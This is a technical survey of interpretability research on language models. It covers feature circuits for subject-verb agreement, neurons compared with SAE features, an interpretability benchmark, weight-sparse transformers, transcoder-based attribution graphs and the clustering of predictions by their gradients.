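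Marks and colleagues exclude the first third of each circuit from all of these scores. Components in the early layers mostly respond to particular words in the prompts that produced the circuit, and the test prompts use different words. A feature for "teacher", for example, can't help with a sentence about an athlete. Excluding these layers is a sensible way to test the general part of the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the circuit includes the features that recognise a new noun as plural.

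### Agreement across a relative clause

For their case study, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that gave small circuits with a faithfulness above 0.2. These were the 86-node circuit for Pythia and a 223-node circuit for Gemma, both with a faithfulness of 0.21.

In a prompt such as "The girls that the teacher sees", both models detect the number of "girls" at that word. The information then follows two pathways. In one, the number detectors feed features that promote matching verb forms whatever the sentence structure. The other also includes features that detect the start of the relative clause, at "that", and others that detect its end. At "sees", the attention block brings the subject's number to that position, where it activates the features that promote "have" over "has".

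Gemma has an additional mechanism, which Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers. These features detect the number of the main noun in a phrase and stay active until the phrase ends. One is active throughout a plural noun phrase, except on a singular phrase embedded in it. The trackers promote the matching verb form at every position, most strongly at the last one, so Gemma doesn't depend entirely on retrieving the number from several words back.

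In both models, the circuits for prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features with the relative-clause circuits, and many of the same features detect both kinds of interruption. This percentage is hard to interpret for Gemma because the node threshold was 0.5 for one circuit and 0.073 for the other, and the paper doesn't specify which circuit the 85% is a share of. The circuits for the simple task and for agreement within a clause overlap less with these two. They consist of number detectors in early layers and verb promoters in later ones, and don't need to detect clause boundaries.

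With the numbers from the earlier example, a faithfulness of 0.21 would correspond to a preference of 0.79 nats, or odds of about 2.2 to 1 for the correct verb, compared with 20 to 1 for the full model. The annotated circuit therefore does the task, but far less well than the full model. Each of its nodes had a sizeable estimated effect, which is good evidence that features of these kinds take part in agreement, but not that the two pathways make up most of the mechanism.

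Larger circuits recover most of the performance, but nobody has annotated them. The additional nodes may be weaker versions of the same number detectors and verb promoters, in which case the account is basically right, or they may do something the diagram omits. The score can't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the researchers found, because nodes can depend on one another. If a pathway needs ten features and the circuit has only nine, those nine may contribute nothing to the score.

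Some nodes also lack an interpretation of their own. Marks and colleagues label error nodes by their position in the network or by the group of features around them, which assumes that the error carries the same information as its neighbours. In Gemma, they do not annotate a set of features that fire mainly on the beginning-of-text marker. These features can strongly affect the output, but their activations and the tokens they promote suggest no clear meaning.

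### Whether people can read the features

A feature circuit is useful to people only if they can understand its features. In the Pythia-70M ratings mentioned earlier, human raters saw the tokens on which a unit fired most strongly, example passages, and the tokens whose probability changed most when the unit was ablated. They described the unit and then scored it.

The 30 features with the largest effect on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3 out of 100 for interpretability, about ten points more than random features. The 30 most important neurons averaged 30.2, slightly less than random neurons. The agreement features still scored well below those of the profession classifier, perhaps because grammatical roles are harder to recognise from examples than topics are. That would fit the annotators' tendency to miss grammatical roles.

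These ratings measure how well people felt they understood a unit. Marks and colleagues do not report testing whether people could use the written descriptions to predict when a unit would fire, and they did not collect their own ratings for Gemma.

### Which neurons to compare with

The argument for learned features is that their circuits are smaller and easier to read than circuits of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that this comparison used the wrong neurons.

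An MLP block first computes a list of hidden activations, one per neuron, applying a nonlinear function to each separately. A matrix then mixes these into the output vector that the block adds to the residual stream. The neuron circuits of Marks and colleagues use the coordinates of this output vector, the attention output and the residual stream.

The mixing can make a simple computation look complicated. Suppose one hidden neuron detects plural nouns, has an activation of 3, and writes to four output coordinates with weights 0.4, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The outputs are then 1.2, −0.6, 1.5 and 0.3. A circuit needs one node to represent this computation if its nodes are hidden neurons, but four if they are output coordinates. In a real model, one neuron can affect every output coordinate, and thousands of neurons write to the same coordinates.

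The nonlinear function also makes hidden neurons more likely to be meaningful than the axes of the output space. Rotating the output axes and adjusting the weights that read from them would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A rotation of the hidden neurons would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. This makes training more likely to align features with individual hidden neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

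The paper tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four agreement tasks. Using hidden neurons instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When scored with integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Relevance patching closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The neuron circuits matched the SAE circuits without using any uninterpreted vectors, whereas the SAE circuits could include error nodes, as in the original set-up.

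Hidden neurons keep their advantage over MLP outputs when the scoring uses single prompts and a baseline of zero instead of contrastive pairs. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they again gave circuits roughly 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did and came close to the SAEs. Quadrupling the number of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B made little difference. Marks and colleagues had found a gap of about 100 times between features and neurons in Gemma-2-2B, and their choice of neurons could account for most of it.

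The distribution of scores helps explain the difference. Hidden neurons have more extreme scores than MLP outputs, so a few of them account for more of the total effect. The highest-scoring hidden neurons are also spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two.

However, the two papers' node counts are not directly comparable. Marks and colleagues put attention, MLP and residual-stream nodes into one circuit and ablate the remaining nodes of all three types. The newer paper builds a separate circuit for each type of activation. Its 200 neurons are enough when the other MLP neurons are ablated, but the attention blocks are not candidates for removal and presumably run as normal. When the subject and verb are far apart, the model relies on attention to move the subject's number to the verb, so a full account would also need nodes for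 that step.

The paper also doesn't show that hidden neurons are as easy to interpret as SAE features. It examines a 500-neuron circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase and finds some neurons with clear roles, such as one that fires on plural nouns in several languages. Others are less clear, such as one that goes positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on an assortment of Russian nouns and pronouns. The automatic descriptions are often worse. For a neuron that goes negative on plural subjects in English, one description refers to the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can").

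The paper concedes that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The claim that small circuits require learned features now looks weak. It is more plausible that learned features are easier to interpret than neurons, but this lacks a fair comparison. The ratings for Pythia don't provide one because their "neurons" include the mixed coordinates. A direct test would have people rate hidden neurons and SAE features from the same model on the same scale.

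### A common benchmark

Part of the difficulty is that each study chooses its own tasks, units and scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix these choices in advance in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and keep a private test set. Three of them, including Mueller, also worked on the feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, so they had no obvious reason to favour a result against SAEs.

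The benchmark's tasks are:

- naming the recipient when one of two people gives the other an object, the task that also served to test relevance patching (40,000 examples);
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits (about 75,000);
- multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, such as the colour of a box (260);
- school science questions, in an easy set of 5,000 and a hard set of 2,500.

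The main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

Their circuit track splits faithfulness into two scores, because researchers had been using one word for two goals. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the model's edges. Then

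CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far its behaviour is from the model's. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.3 because it omits nodes that push towards wrong answers, this raises its CPR but adds a deviation of 0.3 to its CMD. CMD fits the purpose of a feature circuit better, since Marks and colleagues deliberately keep nodes that harm performance.

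Averaging over sizes avoids choosing a threshold, but it gives very little weight to small circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and the range from 10% upwards makes up 90% of the integral. A method that finds an excellent circuit with 1% of the edges could therefore score only slightly better than a method that needs 5%. A method whose circuits recover nothing at half the edges and everything at 100% would have a CMD of about 0.75, almost the same as the 0.74 that random rankings average on Llama 3.1.

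Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask did best on this track. The score of 0.08 given earlier for attribution patching on Llama 3.1 is an average CMD for circuits built from edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reproduces results in which the corresponding node method scores 0.45. Keeping a node keeps all its connections, including those the task doesn't use, which may explain much of the gap. The edge method's CMD is 0.01 for naming the recipient but 0.18 for the hard science questions, so results on template tasks like agreement may not predict results on more realistic tasks well. The track's units are attention heads and MLP blocks, so it doesn't compare SAE features with neurons.

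The benchmark's other track starts from a variable that a researcher expects the model to compute, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A method must find the features that carry this variable in a hidden vector. The test copies those features from a prompt with a different correct position and checks whether the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns suitable directions from labelled examples of such swaps, did best. SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the vector.

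The success of DAS is unsurprising, because it trains on the kind of intervention that the test uses, while an SAE is trained without information about which variable matters. The tie between SAE features and coordinates is more damaging to the case for SAE features, because these coordinates are the less favourable kind of neuron, the kind that needed 15 to 100 times as many nodes in the agreement circuits. The results may be compatible, because the agreement experiments measure how few units can explain a behaviour, whereas this track measures how well a selected set of units controls one chosen variable. A large group of coordinates may control that variable as well as a small group of features, even if no single coordinate means anything.

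Entrants in a later competition on the benchmark improved methods for both finding circuits and locating variables. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the successful approaches to finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable. For locating variables, substantial gains came from methods that used nonlinear functions during training. These gains are some evidence against the assumption, shared by SAEs and DAS, that a concept corresponds to a linear direction. The evidence is not conclusive, because a more flexible method can also find patterns that control the output without matching how the model normally represents the concept.

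### Training the model to have readable neurons

Another option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret than those in ordinary models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

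The models had to complete 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm learned which nodes it could remove while keeping the loss at 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The algorithm replaced each removed node's value with its average over the whole training distribution. This is a harder test than the one for agreement circuits, which uses averages over the task's own prompts and so preserves everything those prompts have in common.

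At the same loss on a task, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall ability. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The size comparison needs care because Gao and colleagues measure a circuit by its edges, or nonzero weights, and a sparse model has fewer edges between the same number of nodes by design. The ordinary models' nodes also include coordinates of the residual stream, and the experiment has no SAE circuits, so it doesn't show that sparse training gives smaller circuits than learned features do.

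The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the earliest MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. These steps make up the whole algorithm, which uses no error nodes. The circuit's components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9.

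A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a stronger test than ablation, because its mechanism predicted an error that nobody had looked for. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another uses a high average to detect a nested list. If this is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close one bracket where it needs two. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The agreement circuits have not passed a comparable test.

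These are favourable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day of researcher time on each. They removed some redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand, and the simple description of it omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. On more complicated tasks, the models still spread concepts over several nodes that also have other functions.

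The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. When they changed the "which mark" signal in a four-layer sparse model and translated the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

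## Circuits for a single prompt, traced through transcoders

Gao and colleagues got readable parts by training a new model. Transcoders provide similarly readable parts for an existing model, because they replace only its MLP blocks. A researcher can also use them to find a circuit from a single prompt, without a matching prompt for comparison or a dataset to average over. The researcher picks one output token and traces the computation backwards to the features that produced it.

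Tracing a circuit for a single prompt falls between the supervised and unsupervised settings, because it uses no labels or contrast but a person still chooses which output token to explain. The metric is that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Without a contrast, a circuit for the answer "Austin" includes features for "capital" as well as Texas, and the researcher has to work out afterwards which are interesting.

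### Replacing the MLP blocks

An SAE feature before an MLP block affects a feature after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one prompt. Patching that prompt can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

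Their solution was the transcoder, which others had proposed but not explored. It is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here z is the list of feature activations. The training loss is the same as for an SAE, with the block's output as the target. Each hidden unit is a feature with two directions. The encoder direction e determines what activates the feature, and the decoder direction d is what the feature adds to the residual stream. A feature i in an earlier layer then contributes directly to the input of a later feature j at the same token by

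zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

If dᵢ is (0.5, 1, 0) and eⱼ is (0.8, 0.2, 0.6), their dot product is 0.6. Feature i then contributes 1.8 on a prompt where its activation is 3, and 0.6 on a prompt where its activation is 1. Only the activation changes between prompts, because the dot product is computed from the weights.

The same calculation with token embeddings in place of dᵢ shows which tokens would activate a feature, without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish and similar surnames.

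Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features appeared to fire on a single token regardless of context.

### Why the connections become linear

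Connections between token positions go through attention. Each head first computes an attention pattern, a nonlinear step that sets how much each position receives from each earlier one. The head then multiplies the vector at each source position by a fixed matrix and sums the results, weighted by the pattern. This second step is linear, so freezing the pattern at its values for one prompt makes the whole head linear. Holding the divisor in layer normalisation constant, as in relevance patching, makes that operation linear too.

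Suppose a head gives an earlier token an attention weight of 0.4, and the head's matrix turns dᵢ into a vector whose dot product with eⱼ is 0.5. The connection then has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so if feature i has an activation of 3 on the earlier token, it contributes 0.6 to the input of feature j. Unlike the strength of a direct connection, this strength applies only to the prompt the attention weight came from.

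With transcoders in place and everything else frozen, each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge weights therefore need no approximation, whereas Marks and colleagues had to approximate theirs with gradients through a nonlinear function. But these edges describe a substitute for the model, so the uncertainty is in how closely the substitute resembles the original.

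### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach at Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output in layer ℓ adds up contributions from all features up to that layer:

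ŷ_ℓ = W(1→ℓ)·a₁ + W(2→ℓ)·a₂ + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a_ℓ

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations in layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) holds the directions that those features write to layer ℓ.

Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent this with one feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to follow but can misrepresent the model. In the ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features activated each other in turn, which the CLT's version does not show.

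Substituting the CLT for all the MLP blocks produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time on ordinary text, counting only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens makes this a demanding test, but that much disagreement still shows that the two models are not equivalent. Their larger CLT, with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, reconstructs MLP outputs less accurately, with a normalised error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the smaller CLT.

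To study one prompt, they therefore add back whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct, as a constant at each layer and position. This local replacement model has the same output as the original on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produces its output. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the features active at each position, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

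A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all linear paths between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. It multiplies the edges along each path and adds up the paths, which gives each node's total influence on the output. If A is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of all influences is

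B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose the output logit receives 3 from one feature and −1 from another, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The stronger feature gets half its input from a word in the prompt and half from an error node, while the weaker one gets all its input from the word. The word's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error's is 0.375. A feature that lowers the logit still counts as influential, and contributions that cancel out count in full.

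By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose these percentages by hand, as Marks and colleagues did their thresholds. For one prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the number of nodes kept from 236 to 55, and lowering it to 70% left 27.

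Several of the remaining features often play the same role. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. A researcher therefore groups the three by hand into a supernode and treats them as one unit. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found that no single rule produced the groupings they needed, because the right grouping depends on the claim the researcher wants to make about the mechanism.

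### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital.

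The graph contains both a two-step reasoning route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin" features. The shortcut consists of direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then tested these connections in the original model. They suppressed each supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

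Their most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output the capital of the substituted state. But the swap doesn't show how much of the original answer comes from the two-step route, because the shortcut could also have been strong enough to produce "Austin". Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

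Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) that Gemma-2-2B also activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features, alongside shortcuts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried 100 questions of this form on Gemma, half about US states and half about countries. A language model formed the supernodes and found one for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. That model also saw the question, so its own knowledge that Dallas is in Texas may have helped it. The interventions are better evidence, because setting these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, even on questions that Gemma originally got wrong.

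Tracing without a contrast is most useful when the researcher's guess is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. But after a line ending in "grab it", the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Suppressing these features and activating a "green" feature there changed the final word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. A contrast designed to study rhyming at the end of the line could easily have missed these earlier features.

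### How well the graphs predict interventions

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are among these successes, and even there the graphs describe only a small part of what the model does. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the CLT lacks features for some of the words.

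The interventions are also less independent of the graphs than they appear. Both Anthropic papers use constrained patching, in which the researcher computes the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holds them fixed, so that the change can't have knock-on effects within that range. Suppose the graph has A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the answer. With attention frozen, suppressing A is nearly certain to lower B, because the edge between them is a fixed calculation. The experiment therefore tests the graph mainly by showing whether C and the answer change too.

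Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so they use negative multiples instead. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. An effect at unnatural strengths shows that the model can respond to a feature, but not that it normally depends on it. This is less of a concern for the results of Patel and colleagues, who set the features to zero and no lower.

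A broader test compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of ablating every feature on 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of this agreement probably comes from direct connections that constrained patching nearly guarantees. In a similar test of graphs for three image-generation models, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median correlations between 0.57 and 0.69.

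When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The effects differed more with each further layer, especially in size. Larger CLTs matched the original slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reconstructed the activations better. Long chains of features in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

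### Attention, errors and absent features

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how induction heads found that word. Older methods had already explained this, so the newer method is worse in this respect.

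Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. A head scores each pair of positions by combining the vector at the receiving position (the query) with the vector at the source (the key). If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ·aⱼ·(vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

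where i runs over the query's features, j over the key's, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. In the "Sally" example, important pairs involved features for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed those features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

The method also explained the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the original graphs had traced only to the letter "B". The heads attend to "correct answer" features on the text of the right option, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. The scores don't fully determine the attention pattern, though, because positions compete for attention. To identify which head carries each connection, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream. Connections through the MLP blocks are no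 longer linear with these SAEs, so the method loses the main advantage of transcoders.

Reconstruction errors are a more general problem, and they can fill a graph when the prompt is unlike the text that trained the transcoder. When Claude refused a malware request disguised with scrambled letters, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error. The graph contained features related to refusal but couldn't show what had activated them. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that error nodes in open models are also often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

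Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, just as zero ablation does. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. These suppressed features are needed to explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but they don't appear in the graph. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". They expect such contrastive pairs to be important in many circuit analyses, so the method sometimes still needs a contrasting prompt.

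### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes one run of the model, and a general algorithm may look quite different. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had kept the estimated size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

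The addition graph relies on "lookup" features, such as one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. *The Circuits Research Landscape* says transcoders can "shatter" this geometry into separate features for different combinations of inputs. A graph can then predict each sum correctly without showing the rule that connects the sums.

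The fixed weights between features can be computed without any prompts, but they don't by themselves show which features interact in practice. Because millions of features share the residual stream, Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that never activate together. When they restricted the analysis to features active on 10,000 addition problems, most connections became interpretable. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed those for "say a number ending in 5". This works because a person chose a narrow and well-understood task.

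Features may also be too specific to match across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Merging graphs therefore requires grouping features with similar roles, which can take one to two hours per graph by hand.

Recent attempts to automate the grouping use different kinds of evidence. *ADAG* (2026) uses a whole dataset of questions about capitals to record which inputs contribute to each neuron and which outputs the neuron contributes to. It then clusters the neurons by these profiles into 64 supernodes and automatically describes each supernode. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of the original prompt and groups features by their activity on them. For example, a Texas feature should stay active if the city changes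 to Houston but not if it changes to Oakland.

Patel and colleagues used the simplest method, having GPT-5 mini group features into supernodes by their written descriptions, at 5 to 60 cents per graph. When a language model had to pick out a supernode's member from ten feature descriptions, it succeeded 67% of the time for human groupings and 81% for automatic ones of similar size. This test favours the automatic method because that method also groups features using descriptions of this kind. Human and automatic groupings tied at 82% when the task was to recognise text that activates a supernode's features. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to recover the known structure.

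When graphs are this easy to build, a search doesn't have to start from a suspected behaviour. Patel and colleagues built graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model rate how interesting they were. They inspected the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. Further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may already have been representing the river it would go on to name. Patel and colleagues did not test this with an intervention, and they still chose the criteria for an interesting graph themselves.

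## Circuits for behaviours found by clustering text

Patel and colleagues built one graph per snippet of text, so each graph explained a single prediction. Marks and colleagues instead used an algorithm to group predictions from a large part of The Pile that Pythia-70M seems to make in similar ways. They then computed one feature circuit per group, producing thousands of circuits. The grouping method comes from an earlier paper by team member Eric Michaud.

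### Comparing predictions by their gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat each next-token prediction as one sample, made up of a context and the token that followed it. For each sample, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which is a list of millions of numbers, one per weight. Two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have gradients that are large for the same weights and point in similar directions, while gradients for predictions that rely on different parts should barely overlap.

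Confident predictions have small gradients because they leave little loss to reduce. Michaud and colleagues therefore rescale every gradient to length 1 and compare only directions. The cosine similarity of two gradients is then their dot product. For example, in a model with two weights, three samples might have the gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The similarity is then 0.8 between the first and second, 0.6 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third.

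The next step converts each cosine C into an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(C)/π, which lies between 0 and 1. The three cosines become about 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, so even a pair with a cosine of 0 has a similarity of 0.5. Spectral clustering then treats the samples as a network, with these similarities as the link strengths, and divides it into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. With two groups, it would put (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in one and (0, 1) in the other.

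The sample (0.8, 0.6) may rely on both mechanisms, but the algorithm must assign it to one group. Clustering therefore assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic".

They applied the method to 10,000 tokens that Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model at the time, predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, and divided them into 400 clusters. Many of the clusters showed a coherent behaviour. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually for a recognisable reason. A few were more abstract, such as one where the correct tokens were different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence.

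The method probably favours clusters whose examples have the same correct token. Backpropagation starts at the output, where the gradient depends mainly on which token was correct, so two predictions of the same token have partly similar gradients even if the model reached them differently.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues clustered text to test a theory of why larger models do better. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of their size, yet some abilities appear suddenly. The theory explains both by supposing that models learn discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. In this theory, models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger models have room for more.

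Suppose the k-th most common quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n quanta still has avoidable loss on every token that needs one of the others. Summed over the remaining quanta, this loss is proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, avoidable loss falls as the same power of model size. Michaud and colleagues measured α ≈ 0.083 for the Pythia models, so a model with ten times as many parameters should have about 17% less avoidable loss.

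The theory holds in an artificial task built to satisfy it. The task has 500 subtasks that occur with very unequal frequency. In each one, the network must decide whether three particular bits out of 100 add up to an odd or an even number. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but their average performance across all subtasks improved smoothly.

The evidence from language is weaker. If predicting each token depended on a single quantum, the loss on that token should drop only at the model size where that quantum first appears. Michaud and colleagues found such tokens, but more often the loss improved at several sizes. Either most tokens depend on several quanta or the learning isn't discrete.

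Cluster sizes provide another test of the theory, since they should follow the same power law as the frequencies. The theory predicts a slope of −1.08 on a log-log plot of size against rank, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The measurement is consistent with the theory but too imprecise to be a strong test of it.

Feature circuits don't need the theory to be true. They need only the weaker claim that similar gradients often indicate similar mechanisms.

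### Other ways to represent a prediction

Marks and colleagues tried five kinds of vector as input to the clustering:

- the model's ordinary activations;
- the activations of SAE features;
- the estimated effect on the loss of setting each ordinary activation to zero;
- the estimated effect of setting each SAE feature to zero;
- the gradient with respect to the weights, as in the original method.

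The activations and effects were either taken from the last few positions before the predicted token or summed over the whole context. Activations record what the model has represented, whether or not it matters for the next token. For example, in "the defendant should be allowed", features for legal language may be active without making "to" more likely. Clustering by activations could group this text with other legal text, while clustering by effects should give more weight to its grammar. The paper doesn't report which input gave the best clusters.

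Besides applying the limit on loss described earlier, Marks and colleagues removed any sample whose last context token and correct next token had already appeared side by side in the context. Such samples are common among a model's confident predictions and could otherwise have filled many of the clusters with copying.

For the four inputs based on activations and effects, the researchers used spectral clustering on 8,192 samples. Spectral clustering needs a similarity for every pair of samples, which means 67 million numbers for 8,192 samples and 10 billion for 100,000. They wanted the larger sample for gradients, so they used k-means instead. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each sample to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps, so it never compares samples with each other.

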